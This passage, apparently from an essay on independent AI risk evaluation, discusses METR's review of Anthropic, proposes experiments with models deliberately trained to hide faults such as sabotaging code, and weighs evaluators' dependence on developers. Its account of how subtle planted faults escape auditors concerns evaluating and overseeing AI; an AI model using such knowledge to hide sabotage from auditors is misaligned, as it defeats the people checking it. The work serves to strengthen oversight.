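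By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. This is slightly reassuring, but if one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the company, interviewing one at random would have had only a 20 per cent chance of finding such a person. Interviewing ten would have raised the chance to 89 per cent. Employees who answer a company-wide request for volunteers may not be typical, so METR's freedom to approach others was valuable.

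METR had also asked Anthropic to make its answers available inside the company, so that employees could object if something was wrong. That is also a good safeguard, but it conflicts with the interviews, because employees who have read the answers can no longer give an uninfluenced account. METR could have avoided this by doing the interviews before the answers were circulated.

These interviews could have shown whether Anthropic's account of the facts depended on who was giving it, but they would not have protected METR's own judgement, because METR had read the answers. Blind interviews would be especially useful for establishing facts that no test can reveal, such as whether the company had penalised a model for writing down suspicious thoughts.

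### Testing evaluators on models with planted faults

The experiment on old cases described earlier would show how much a developer's estimate shifts evaluators' judgments, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because nobody knows the true risk in those cases. Researchers could test accuracy by training some models to have a hidden fault, such as sabotaging a certain kind of code, and leaving others without one. Evaluators would then examine the models without knowing which ones had the fault.

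Every evaluator would receive the same evidence about each model. For each evaluator and model, the researchers would randomly include the developer's verdict, omit it or replace it with a different one. An evaluator might see "low risk" for one faulty model, "high risk" for another and no verdict for a third. The researchers would then compare the conditions by how many faults evaluators found and how often they reported a fault in a sound model.

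Measuring how a developer's verdict affects evaluators requires both their detection rate and their false alarm rate. Suppose evaluators who see no verdict find the fault in 70 per cent of faulty models and wrongly report one in 20 per cent of sound models, while those who see a verdict of "low risk" find only 50 per cent of the faults. If their false alarms also fall, to about 9 per cent, they can still tell faulty models from sound ones just as well but want more evidence before they report a fault. A developer could correct for that by treating milder warnings as serious. If the false alarms stay at 20 per cent, the verdict has made the evaluators worse at telling the models apart, perhaps because they stopped looking in the right places. It would then be better to withhold the verdict until they had finished.

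The study would need about 93 judgements in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If we treat the judgements as independent, 24 evaluators who each examined eight faulty models would be enough to compare "low risk" with no verdict. They would also need to examine some sound models, and testing the "high risk" verdict would take more people or more models. This is expensive but not unreasonable, and the researchers could start with one-day reviews.

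The planted faults would have to be subtle. In 2025 Anthropic reported trials in which auditors found biases that its researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors' success didn't surprise METR, because the biases were so broad, common and easy to trigger. If everyone finds a fault immediately, the developer's verdict can't make much difference, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that anchoring doesn't affect evaluators.

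Researchers would also need a way to produce the altered verdicts without ruining anyone's trust. If they warned evaluators that some verdicts might be false, the evaluators would give every verdict less weight than in a real review. A better option would be to give several internal teams different parts of the evidence and ask each for an honest verdict. Some teams would get it wrong, so the researchers could randomly choose which team's verdict each evaluator saw without having to invent one.

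Such an experiment could also test the staged procedure. Half the evaluators would record a judgement before seeing the developer's verdict, and the other half would see it from the start. If the first group found more faults by the end, staging would be worth the extra work. If the groups did equally well, evaluators could skip the staging, although a dated first judgement would still help readers interpret the review.

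### Working relations

Staging can protect an evaluator from the influence of a developer's conclusions, but it can't make her less dependent on the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but that companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The same page lists 15 reports on models, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developer. It wrote only three without any company involvement, all about Chinese models. METR can test a public model without permission, but it needs permission to test the unreleased models and internal monitoring that Apollo considers very important.

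Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 staff to check a company with thousands, that the free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

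Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, since an evaluator with no power to punish a company can still tell the public what it finds. METR has published many things that Anthropic must have disliked. But the point about social ties is a real problem for the staged procedure, because sealing a report won't help if the evaluator has already heard over lunch that everyone at the company thinks the model is fine. The third party who keeps the sealed documents could ask evaluators to write down what they have already heard, though people may not remember where they got an impression.

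Dated records are good evidence of when an evaluator wrote a number, but not of whether she believed it. An evaluator who worries about being invited back could soften her first judgement. She knows that she will have to publish it and that a gap between 15 and 3 per cent would embarrass the developer, so she might write 8. The log would then show a small, well-explained change, and readers would think she had been independent all along.

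METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report* shows how working relations can affect a review without changing its conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it left out some unflattering claims and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's key claims. METR didn't always mark these removals, because it had promised to do so only when they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

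A log of changes could have the same problem, because the reason for a change may be a detail the company wants to keep secret. The evaluator should at least be able to publish the numbers. For example, it could write "We lowered our estimate from 15 to 9 per cent because of evidence that Anthropic redacted." Readers would then know which part of the judgement they have to take on trust, and competitors would learn no secrets. Evaluators would need to secure this right in their contracts before the review begins, when the developer doesn't yet know whether the numbers will be embarrassing.

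An evaluator's financial dependence on the developer is hard to fix by contract. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, directly for evaluation work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay for such work, but neither source of money exists yet. Even with independent funding, a company could decide whom to let in. OpenAI has to approve the individual Transluce staff who will work inside it, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Gyges would prefer legally required oversight, because a company that dislikes the results can't cancel it.
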